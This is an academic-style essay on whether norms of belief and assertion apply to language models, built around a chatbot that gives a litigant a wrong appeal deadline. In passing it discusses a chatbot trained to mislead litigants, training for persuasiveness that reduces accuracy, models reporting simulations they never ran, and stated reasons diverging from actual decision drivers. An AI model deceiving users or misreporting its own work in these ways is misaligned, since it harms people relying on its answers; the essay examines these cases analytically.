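Sellars thought that, roughly, every "ought to be" implies an "ought to do". If clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, then, other things being equal and where possible, one ought to bring it about that they do. Chrisman points out that "one" is vague here and separates three ways of making it precise, which give quite different results for "the model ought not to say 30 days".

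On the conditional reading, if someone is responsible for what the model says about court deadlines, that person ought to do what they can to stop it from saying "30 days". Chrisman thinks this is all that follows from the rule about clocks. A developer might have to provide better training data, and a law firm that puts the model on its website might have to check its answers against the court's rules. If nobody is responsible for the model, nobody has to do anything, but the model still ought not to say "30 days".

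On the universal reading, everyone ought to do what they can to stop the chatbot from giving the wrong court deadline. Chrisman accepts a reading like this for moral cases such as outrage about genocide, but it seems implausible for a court deadline. It implies that a baker in Lisbon who has never heard of the court has a duty to fix the chatbot, although the phrase "other things being equal" would excuse her, since almost anything else she might do that day matters more. The universal reading would be more plausible if the chatbot were telling people that a lethal dose of a common drug was safe, because anyone who noticed ought to report it.

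On the existential reading, someone ought to act, though not everyone has to. In Chrisman's example, a child ought to be able to tie his shoes by the age of four, which implies that somebody, presumably a parent or guardian, ought to teach him. Chrisman is inclined to read the oughts of belief this way. If you believe that the earth is flat, members of your epistemic community (the people who share information with you) ought to give you evidence and arguments against it. Some of these duties concern the past. You ought to have read your science books, and your teachers ought to have taught you better. For the chatbot, the developer ought to have tested it on deadlines before release, and somebody ought to correct it now.

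On the existential reading, "the model ought not to say 30 days" implies that someone ought to do something about it, so the claim is false wherever no one has such a duty. If the developer went bankrupt and a copy of the model kept answering questions on a forgotten server, perhaps no one would have that duty, but it would be odd if the bankruptcy made "30 days" an acceptable answer. The duty might pass to whoever finds the server, or to the community at large. But Chrisman admits he has no completely satisfactory explanation of why a community should be responsible for its members' beliefs, and it is harder still to explain why it should be responsible for an abandoned program. The conditional reading avoids this problem, and Chrisman allows that it would serve his purposes just as well, so it seems the better reading for machines.

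On all three readings, the standard applies to the model, and any duties that follow from the rule fall on people. A critic can therefore say both that the model's answer was wrong and that someone should have prevented it.

### Norms that come from functions

The clock ought to strike because somebody wants it to, but the heart ought to pump blood even though nobody designed it to. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers explain such cases by history. On their account, a thing's function is whatever effect explains why things of its kind have survived. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they have survived because they pump, so a heart that thumps without pumping is defective.

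Something that has a function can also fail at it. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that fly past because, in its ancestors' time, those things were usually flies, and flies were food. When the frog catches a speck of dirt, it has failed at what the snapping is for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, add that something can keep its function even if it often fails at it. Prey animals may often react as if a predator were near when none is, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. A chatbot could likewise have the function of giving correct deadlines and get most of them wrong.

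Williams and Bayne mention two applications of this approach to assertion, one by Peter Graham and the other by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp. Both take the function of assertion to be producing true beliefs in hearers. One reason to think so is that if assertions misled people most of the time, people would stop relying on them and there would be little point in making them. If the chatbot's "30 days" is an assertion, it is a defective one because it leaves the litigant with a false belief, whether or not anyone is to blame.

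A norm based on a function is evaluative, which means it sets the standard for whether something is good or bad of its kind, or correct or incorrect. A prescriptive norm directs somebody to do something. An evaluative norm does not by itself imply a prescriptive one. A virus that cannot enter cells because it carries a faulty protein is a defective virus, but nobody has a duty to repair it. A duty to fix the model likewise requires a reason beyond the model's function, such as the harm that wrong deadlines do to litigants. Sellars's rules of criticism go further than pure evaluation, because they are supposed to imply that people should act.

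A norm can also be more or less specific to assertion. Ichikawa (2024), in *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, points out that a remark may be wrong because it is rude, but that rudeness is wrong in any kind of action. The proposed rule that one must assert only what one knows is more specific, since there is no general ban on acting without knowledge, and it is fine to ask or wonder about something one does not know. Norms of function can be general too. The norm that things ought to do what they are for applies to corkscrews as well as chatbots, whereas calling "30 days" false or groundless appeals to a narrower norm.

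### What training selects for

If functions come from history, a language model's functions depend on how its developers trained it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea lists three processes that can give a system functions: natural selection, contributing to the system's own survival, and learning from feedback. Training is a kind of learning from feedback, so to identify the model's functions we need to know what the feedback was on.

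In the first stage of training, the feedback measures how well the model predicts the next token. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this stage with natural selection, because arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, and derives the weights' function from their role in reducing that error. Such a function does not directly concern courts or deadlines.

The difference shows when the facts change but the texts stay the same. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. Most people still write that the capital is Warsaw, and so does a model that nobody has retrained. If the model's task is to name the capital, it now fails, but if its task is to continue text in the most likely way, it still succeeds. The example comes from *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*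 (2025), and the same point applies to the litigant. If the court cut its deadline from 30 days to 14 last month and most web pages still give the old deadline, a good predictor of text should produce "30 days".

Training on ratings can change a language model's task. When raters mark down an answer because it is false, its falsity is part of why the model becomes less likely to give it. Prediction training has no such effect, because it favors the likeliest continuation even when that continuation is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is always to predict the next token, from its ultimate function, which is whatever training has shaped it to achieve by doing so. If the ratings reward truthfulness, that ultimate function can include producing factually correct statements.

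Butlin and Viebahn draw the line in much the same place. They hold that nothing can make assertions unless its outputs have "descriptive functions", meaning roughly that the outputs are supposed to describe how things are, though they deny that this is enough for assertion. Models with only the first stage of training do not meet the condition, because their outputs function at most as probable text. Models later tuned for "groundedness" (roughly, support from sources) or "correctness" may meet it, but the claim does not extend to every chatbot that people have rated.

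The main difficulty is that raters reward what they believe to be true. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, raise this worry about their own view that such training can make truth a standard for a model's internal states. Raters who do not know the deadline can reward "30 days" only for sounding right. In the frog's case, the function concerns flies because flies fed its ancestors and other dark specks did not. A high score plays the role of food in a model's training, so the model's standard depends on what earned the score. That was truth if raters checked answers against the court's rules or a program tested whether a calculation was right, but plausibility if raters went by tone.

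*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) cites a study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If a developer selected for persuasiveness with those methods, a persuasive falsehood would meet the only standard set by the model's training, so it would not be a malfunction.

Accuracy is a poor guide to function for the same reason. Hofweber and colleagues consider a model whose developers train it on text that merely happens to be true, and another whose developers choose the text because it is true. They suggest that only the second has truth as part of its purpose, even though the two models might give identical answers. We judge other things this way too, since we wouldn't say that a stopped clock had done its job when it happened to show the right time.

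*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) objects that training on ratings is too small a step to make the difference between outputs that are about the world and outputs that are not. The models' impressive abilities come from learning to predict text, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, outdid earlier specialised models on many language tasks before anyone had tuned it. The objection has lost some of its force, because developers now put far more effort into rewarding answers that a program can check, such as working code. It was also never clear that the size of the step was the right measure, since a few lines of law can turn a field into a cemetery and change what counts as proper use of the ground while hardly any soil is moved.

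A chatbot may also have a function that does not depend on raters. Williams and Bayne note that people use chatbots for many purposes only because the answers are informative often enough, and that this helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. This is closer to Shea's second process, in which a thing acquires a function by contributing to its own survival. But people also keep using chatbots because they are pleasant, quick and flattering, so by the same reasoning, pleasing users, answering quickly and flattering them would be functions too.

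Today's chatbots most likely have several functions, which can conflict. The answer "30 days" might fulfill one function by being a crisp, highly rated reply but fail at another by misdescribing the court's rules. Whether a particular model has the function of describing things accurately depends on the details of its training, which developers rarely publish in full.

### Are norms like these too cheap?

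Chrisman's own example makes this approach look too easy. By a rule of criticism, a bomb ought to spread shrapnel widely. A bomb that fizzles breaks that rule, yet no decent person wants it to do better. If "the model ought not to say 30 days" is true only in the same sense, it hardly seems worth saying.

Chrisman's conditional reading makes this result somewhat less troubling. It implies only that if anyone is responsible for the bomb's spreading shrapnel, that person ought to see that it does. Morally speaking, there is usually no such person, so the "ought" still applies to the bomb but usually gives no one a reason to act. But in the chatbot's case a litigant may lose an appeal, so someone has a strong reason to act on the "ought".

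A harder case is a chatbot built to mislead. Suppose that a firm of debt collectors trains one to give litigants deadlines that are too long. By the standard of its training, the answer "30 days" succeeds. Most of us would still want to call it wrong, and by a standard that is more than our own wish for a better chatbot. The view of assertion held by Graham, and by Simion and Kelp, can support that judgment, because it assigns the function to assertion in general, whatever the makers of a particular speaker want. A liar's assertions are defective too, even when they do everything the liar hoped. But this view applies to the debt collectors' chatbot only if the chatbot makes assertions. If it does not, its answer is still false as the litigant reads it, and the firm has done wrong, but there may be no standard that the chatbot itself has failed to meet.

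Someone could accept all of this and still object that these norms are just engineering standards, and that talk of belief and assertion adds nothing to an ordinary product specification. On this view, if a company wants its product to give correct deadlines and it gives wrong ones, the company should fix it.

A specification can have an epistemic norm as its content, which is a problem for this objection. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* proposes a design rule under which an AI system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate of its entitlement to do so, which auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". A chatbot built to this rule would have to produce something like the court's own text before it stated a deadline. Being right 99 times in 100 would not be enough, because the paper holds that a reliable process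 does not by itself supply the ground that such a statement needs. No one would impose a rule like that on a thermometer. An engineer could not write the rule without the idea that a claim needs grounds, which comes from our standards for one another.

The objector still has a point. A simple database that printed each deadline with a link to the rule would satisfy the requirement, and nobody would say that the database was justified in believing anything. So the certificate rule applies an epistemic norm to a system's output without showing that the system is a knower in its own right. This fits Sellars's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he grounded norms in principles and standards that people institute together. On that view, the "ought" for the clock and the chatbot comes from us, but so does the toddler's "ought" about the word "red", at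 least until the toddler can apply the rule without help.

If rules of criticism are norms, the first premise of the argument against applying norms to language models is false. That premise said that a norm can apply only to things we can properly hold responsible for breaching it. We cannot hold a clock responsible for anything, so a clock that ought to strike is a counterexample, however minimal the norm. The premise can still be true on Kauppinen's narrower use of "norm", but then the argument shows only that rules with someone accountable for following them do not apply to models. The answer "30 days" could still be incorrect, and it could still be true that the model ought not to give it. The other two premises may also still be true: that only moral agents can properly be held responsible, and that models are not moral agents.

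## Whether a language model has beliefs that can be right, coherent or justified

Norms of belief can apply to a chatbot only if it has beliefs. If nothing in the chatbot amounts to believing that the deadline is 30 days, the sentence on the litigant's screen is still false, but it doesn't express a false belief.

Some philosophers have strict requirements for belief. Keshet requires states that mean something to the system itself, and one could go further and require consciousness or a full understanding of the belief. Ordinary beliefs often don't meet these stricter requirements. A woman in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and a four-year-old can believe that the moon is far away with almost no grasp of how far. A defender of the consciousness requirement could reply that the woman will be conscious again when she wakes, whereas a model will never be conscious.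 The requirement then applies to believers rather than to beliefs, and it needs a separate argument. If it is correct, no experiment on a model's outputs or inner workings could by itself show that the model believes anything.

Others doubt that language models have beliefs because, they say, the models only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Tracking which sentences are true may be a good way to predict what people will write next.

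### Four conditions for a belief-like state

We can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. A model can't receive the dollar and might not want it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs there. They ask whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to work out what to write. The usual tool is a probe, a separate program that is given only the model's internal numbers, not the sentence, and is used to detect the mark from them. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling such a mark belief-like, and a model can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

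Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right on settled facts that the training text covers well, such as capital cities. An obscure court's deadline would be a poor test. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs would not explain why it gets so much right. The condition allows for error, since a model that is right about most courts can still have a false belief about this one.

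Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

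Coherence requires a model's internal marks for truth to fit together. If a model strongly believes that the deadline is 30 days, it should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and rephrasing the claim should make no difference. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Coherence alone doesn't show that a model is marking claims as true, since a mark for "most Westerners believe this" could be about as coherent.

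Uniformity requires a model to mark truth the same way across subjects, such as law and geography. If it does, a probe that works on known facts can also reveal what the model believes about questions nobody has answered. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. The internal direction that separated true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity mainly because it makes beliefs easier to find. A model without it might still have beliefs, stored in several formats.

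Use requires the marks to affect what the model does. Suppose researchers alter a model's internal state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then advises someone to go out in the rain with a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the original mark as a belief. In the litigant's case, changing the mark on "the deadline is 30 days" should change both the chatbot's answer about the deadline and its advice to someone who plans to file on day 20.

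Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. In large models, the probes separated true sentences from false ones well, and shifting the internal states along the direction the probes found reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on varied material found consistent directions across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, large models have something fairly close to beliefs.

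### Belief as a way to predict behaviour

Interpretivists attribute beliefs to make sense of behaviour, so they don't need to examine a model's internal workings. Smolin and Wilder turned this approach into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a response to a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number, the supposed strength of the model's belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

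For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable and more sensitive to wording. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one third, so a coherent believer should treat it like an instruction to act whenever the probability exceeds one third. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act on the bet than on the instruction, but the strongest showed almost no difference.

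Sixteen gauges connected to one boiler would pass a simple version of this test, because the boiler's pressure would predict every reading. But Smolin and Wilder could also predict the strongest models' decisions in areas and kinds of question that they had not used to fit their formula. This is closer to working out what a colleague thinks and predicting how she will act in a new situation. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

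Interpretation also needs a standard of rationality because, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, any behaviour makes sense if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. A model must therefore mostly conform to the norms of belief before it can violate one. If its answers were pure chaos, it would have no beliefs to which the norms could apply.

If a model's stated probability expresses its belief, it should also fit the model's decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely it was that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has, also knowing the diagnosis should not help anyone predict who is ill. But the diagnosis added information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. It added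 only a little for the strongest models, cutting prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. Yamin and colleagues note that even a perfect match would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated enough agent.

Stated reasons match behaviour less well than stated probabilities do. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software that differed in four attributes, such as safety, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple formula based on each model's earlier choices predicted 80.4% of its new ones. But the attribute the model named had the most weight in the formula only 61.0% of the time.

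In some of these mismatches, two considerations had nearly equal weight. But Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases in which the main reason according to the formula differed from the one the model stated. Removing the formula's main reason from the description changed the model's choice in 59.2% of them, while removing the model's stated reason changed it in only 36.0%. The formula was therefore often a better guide to the choice than the model's stated reason. People misreport their reasons too, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Freedman and Toni claim only "superficial belief", a weak kind that shows up in particular decisions.

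### When coherence norms apply

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a model's internal states, if they represent the world, ought to be coherent. They distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, which is arational because standards of rationality do not apply to it. Their argument that these standards do apply to some models has three premises.

1. A belief is a representation whose standard of correctness is truth.
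2. Suitable training can give a model representations with that standard.
3. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.
4. So a model with such training ought not to have contradictory beliefs.

The first premise separates belief from imagination. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, while someone who only imagines it is not. The second premise holds only if the training rewards truth. For a model that has learned only to predict text, coherence could even be a defect, because its task is to capture the patterns in its training text, which is full of contradictions.

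This argument for coherence is less secure than it looks. Someone who believes both that the deadline is 30 days and that it isn't must have one true belief, while someone who believes only that it is 30 days may have none. A stronger argument for coherence uses degrees of belief, or credences.

Hofweber and colleagues derive a model's credences from the probabilities it gives to words. For example, they ask the model whether the deadline is 30 days, add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and do the same for no. They don't count evasive replies.

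credence = yes ÷ (yes + no)

If a model answers yes with probability 0.42, no with probability 0.18 and evasively with probability 0.40, its credence is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.7. The same model might give yes and no equal probabilities when asked whether the deadline is *not* 30 days, so its credence in the negation would be 0.5. The two credences add up to 1.2, but by the rules of probability they should add up to 1.

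A bookmaker could exploit this. If your credence in a claim is 0.7, you should be willing to pay up to 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if the claim is true. The model would pay 0.70 for a ticket on 30 days and 0.50 for a ticket against it, a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, whatever the court's rule is, so the model gets back 1.00 and loses 0.20. If its credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the model for 0.90 and collect 1.00. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. As Filbry, Melo and Gal explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), credences are open to a Dutch book exactly when they break the axioms of probability.

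A model has no money to lose, so the bets only reveal the inconsistency. Hofweber and colleagues use a proof by James Joyce about accuracy to explain what is wrong with it. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better.

| Credence in "30 days" and in its negation | Score if the deadline is 30 days | Score if it is not |
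|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (incoherent) | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (coherent) | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (coherent) | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 |

A model that gives a claim a credence of 0.7 and its negation 0.5 is incoherent, because the two should sum to 1. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would be closer to the truth whether or not the claim is true. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival like this, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent. But coherence does not guarantee accuracy. The true deadline is 14 days, so a model that is coherently confident that it is 30 days is far less accurate than the incoherent model.

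It can also be hard to tell whether an incoherent model has broken a norm or followed a different one. Developers typically train a model on contradictory text and then reward it for truthful answers. When the model contradicts itself, it may be failing to answer truthfully or successfully reproducing the patterns in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues trained a model on partly artificial text, varying the amount of incoherence, and found that the model's probabilities tracked that amount. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms have some effect on models, but it could equally be a sign that the model learned its text well.

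### Tests of coherence and updating

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of future events. For example, a model should not think a film more likely to score at least 95% with reviewers than at least 90%. When asked related questions in separate chats, the models broke the rules of probability more than half the time in almost every test. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

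Whether a model is coherent therefore depends partly on what we take the believer to be. It might be the model, meaning the weights that all its conversations share, or an instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. Each instance can be coherent even when the model is not, because instances can disagree with each other. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If a litigant gets "30 days" in one chat and "14 days" in another, the answers may come from two believers who disagree rather than from one incoherent believer.

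Beliefs should also change in line with Bayes' theorem when new evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives a 30-day deadline three times the probability of a 14-day one and rules out all others. It then reads a page that it would be 12 times as likely to find if the deadline were 14 days as if it were 30. The odds of 3 to 1 in favour of 30 days become 3 to 12, so the model should give 14 days a probability of 0.8.

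*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models follow this rule. One item compared a model's credences about whether a speaker's favourite author was Shakespeare or Jane Austen, before and after the speaker said they preferred social observers. Across 6,460 comparisons, larger models generally came closer to the theorem, but every model changed its credences too little. An 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 moved, on average, about 46% as far as it should have on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, it would treat the page about the deadline as only about three times as likely under a 14-day rule and end up almost undecided.

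The models in this test had learned only to predict text, so on Hofweber and colleagues' view they had no beliefs to update. If so, a system can apparently come close to satisfying a norm that does not apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that updating norms apply yet even to models trained to be truthful, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system that cannot perceive anything. But they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a user who pastes in the court's rule seems to give the chatbot the same kind of evidence.

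Newer models update on evidence much better if they can write out their reasoning first. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments, and supplied all the probabilities needed to identify a sample. Without written reasoning, the models soon strayed from Bayes' theorem, but with it the best were nearly exact. In a harder version with no exact solution, models reported results from simulations they had not run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it carried out real simulations and matched the ideal reasoner.

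These results show that models can do the calculation, but a student can calculate a probability from the numbers in an exercise without believing the answer. A game of twenty questions was a better test of belief, because Filbry and colleagues compared each model's conclusions with its own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. Reasoning helped in the game too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

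### How stable the beliefs are

A believer with consistent opinions might still abandon them at the slightest challenge. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris. The paper measures a belief's stability by considering the other claims that the model does not reject, and calculating the share of them that the model could assume and still hold the belief.

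In tests of 12 models, the median score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical facts. Belief strength alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. Dies and colleagues then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more on average than more stable beliefs of similar strength.

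A user may not notice when a model's internal state shifts. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a game in which a model secretly picks something from a list and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The user can catch the model if it contradicts an earlier answer, but the model could switch unnoticed to another item that fits all its answers so far. But a secret choice is more like an intention than a belief, because no fact about the world makes it right or wrong.

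*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that further training on code and mathematics made models' beliefs more consistent, while greater size alone did not. But the models with that training also made more logical errors, so a model can become more consistent in one respect and less so in another.

### What remains of the norms if belief comes in degrees

The truth norm changes most, because a credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false. It can only be closer to the truth or further from it, so the norm becomes a demand for the kind of accuracy the Brier score measures. One way to keep the original norm is to adopt what philosophers call the Lockean thesis, that a model believes whatever it gives a high enough credence, such as 0.9. A model with a credence of 0.7 in "30 days" would then not believe it, and would overstate its view by stating it without qualification.

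Counting any credence above some threshold as a belief causes trouble for logical coherence, however. A model with a credence of 0.95 in each of ten unrelated claims would believe each claim, but it would not believe that all ten are true, because the probability of that is only about 0.6. The credences themselves do not conflict, since coherence requires a credence of about 0.6 in the whole set.

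The evidence norm applies to language models almost unchanged, and requires a model to believe a claim as strongly as the evidence supports it. If a model has read only the court's old rule, its high confidence in 30 days is justified but inaccurate. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model that has read most of the high-quality internet. Justification is therefore hard to measure in general, though it is easier to judge when a user has just pasted in the court's current rule and the model still says 30 days.

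None of these norms requires the believer to be a moral agent. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and Hofweber and colleagues' premises do not mention blame, and Joyce's proof depends only on how far beliefs are from the truth. A dog that waits at the door for an owner who is away for the week believes something false, but nobody thinks the dog has done wrong. If belief and moral agency both require consciousness, a model without consciousness has neither. In that case, the model is exempt from norms of belief because it lacks consciousness, not because nobody can blame it.

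## The truth, knowledge and justification norms applied to a model's statements

Norms of belief concern what goes on inside a model, which the litigant never sees. The litigant sees a statement, and philosophers have proposed separate rules for statements:

- The truth norm: one must assert something only if it is true.
- The knowledge norm: one must assert something only if one knows it.
- The justification norm: one must assert something only if one has good reason to believe it.

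The knowledge norm is the most demanding of the three, because knowledge must be true and can't be a lucky guess. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Timothy Williamson, thinks the norm defines assertion as the rules of chess define chess. In his view, asserting something without knowing it is like giving an order without the authority to do so.

Cappelen and Dever leave to future research whether a machine-learning system can follow rules like these. Even if none can, all three norms could apply to a chatbot as rules of criticism, provided it makes assertions.

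### Evidence for the knowledge norm

G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. The knowledge norm explains why. Anyone who asserts the sentence asserts both halves, so the norm requires them to know both. But if they know that dogs bark, the second half is false, so they cannot know it. Nobody can satisfy the norm by asserting this sentence, even when it is true. The truth norm offers no such simple explanation. *Moore perspective-taking* (Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, 2026) reports six experiments with 600 people, which confirmed that sentences like Moore's sound better than outright contradictions. Their oddness therefore does seem to need its own explanation.

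Lotteries provide another argument. Suppose a large lottery has been drawn but nobody has announced the result. It seems wrong to say flatly "My ticket didn't win", though this is almost certainly true. Williamson's explanation is that the speaker doesn't know it, because high probability is not enough for knowledge.

Some chatbot answers rely on odds in this way. A model might say "30 days" because most courts allow 30 days and it has no information about this one. It would then give the same answer whatever this court's rule was. An answer based on many texts about this court is different, because those texts would probably have given another figure if the rule had been different.

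People also commonly respond to assertions with "How do you know?", even when the speaker hasn't mentioned knowing. "Do you really know that?" is a sharper challenge, and "You don't know that!" rejects the speaker's authority altogether. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, adds that "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" ask for the same thing, and that "I don't know" is a normal way to decline to answer either. Adding "I think" weakens a claim, so a chatbot that wrote "30 days, I think" would commit itself to less than one that wrote only "30 days". This suggests that a chatbot that leaves out "I think" presents its claim as knowledge.

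Benton concedes that not everyone finds the lottery statement improper. His case depends on the claim that one norm explains all these patterns, while rival norms need a separate explanation for some of them.

### Blameless mistakes and what ordinary speakers require

Suppose a librarian looks up the appeal deadline on the court's website, finds "30 days" and tells a litigant, but the website is wrong. Critics of the knowledge norm, including Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey, think that someone like the librarian has said nothing improper, so the norm of assertion cannot require knowledge or even truth. Williamson replies that she broke the norm but had an excuse, because she reasonably believed she knew the deadline.

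If a chatbot is not a moral agent, all its mistakes are blameless. If blameless mistakes could not breach a norm, a chatbot could not breach even the justification norm, however poor its evidence. The critics therefore have to show that what the librarian said was proper, not just that nobody can blame her for it.

Philosophers have conflicting intuitions about this, so researchers have asked other people. Turri, in *The Distinctive “Should” of Assertability*, gave 200 people in the United States a story about Maria, a watch collector. Someone asks her whether she owns a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and her inventory, which is very reliable but not infallible, lists one. The inventory is right in some versions of the story and wrong in others. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Maria should say she has the watch. The average was 6.36 when she had it and 3.04 when she did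 not, although her evidence was the same. Whether a curious neighbour or a federal prosecutor asked made no significant difference.

Participants also rated how false, immoral, irrational, impolite and illegal Maria's statement would be. Their ratings of falsehood most strongly predicted whether they thought she should make it (a standardised coefficient of −0.56, compared with −0.37 for the other four ratings combined). In a second experiment, 104 people read about a father whose son asks whether two loud bangs were gunshots. Average agreement that the father should say yes was 5.82 when the bangs were gunshots and 2.55 when they were a car backfiring. Turri concludes that the norm of assertion requires truth.

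Kneer and Marsili review later experiments that support the opposite conclusion in *The truth about assertion and retraction*. In 2018, Kneer found that people consistently judged it acceptable to assert a false claim backed by good evidence, but not a true claim made without good evidence. He later found the same pattern among speakers of American English, German and Japanese. In a 2023 study by Pozzi and Mazzarella, confident speakers lost credibility when they made true claims without justification, but not when they made justified claims that were false.

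The two sets of results disagree largely because "should" is ambiguous. If a treasure hunter asks where she should dig, the answer may be "under the oak", because the treasure is there, even if her map points to the barn. That "should" concerns what would achieve her aim and doesn't imply that she breaks any rule by digging at the barn. In 2021, Marsili and Wiegmann repeated Turri's original experiment on Maria and asked participants what they had meant by "should". Most had meant what would serve Maria's aims, not what she was obliged to do. When the researchers changed the wording so that most participants thought about obligation, the answers fitted the justification norm.

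Turri's statistical controls don't remove this ambiguity, because none of the other ratings separates the aim of a statement from the rule for making it. The stories also differed, since Maria knew in Turri's original version that her inventory contained some mistakes, and Reuter and Brössel removed this detail. They asked whether her statement was permissible and found that most people did not require it to be true.

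Participants might still have been excusing Maria. Benton cites research by Turri and Blouw in which roughly half of participants denied that someone who blamelessly broke a rule had broken it. But Kneer and Marsili note that far more than half approved of well-supported false claims. Marsili and Wiegmann also let participants say that Maria had broken the norm inadvertently, and almost none chose that answer. Kneer and Marsili carried out several of the studies they review, but other teams' results agree with theirs.

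This evidence favours the justification norm as a rule about what speakers may say. Kneer and Marsili still treat truth as the standard for whether an assertion succeeds. This distinction suits chatbots because a litigant who asks one for a deadline wants a true answer, and we can call a false answer unsuccessful without accusing the chatbot of anything.

### Assertions without belief, and other objections

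Both the knowledge norm and the justified-belief norm defended by Jonathan Kvanvig normally require the speaker to believe what they assert. Lackey thinks this is too strict. She describes "selfless assertions", in which someone has excellent evidence for a claim and appreciates its strength but, for reasons unrelated to the evidence, cannot believe it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Assertion and Belief*. A visitor to a glass skywalk has seen the inspection results and crossed safely many times, but still expects the glass to give way. If a nervous friend asks her about it, "It's safe" seems the right answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Lackey's norm requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, whether or not the speaker does.

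Rosenkranz (2021), in *Problems for factive accounts of assertion*, offers a logical objection to every norm that requires truth, including the knowledge norm. He thinks defenders of the knowledge norm need three principles:

1. One ought not to assert something without knowing it.
2. If one knows something, and would still know it while asserting it, one may assert it.
3. One may assert something only if one knows it.

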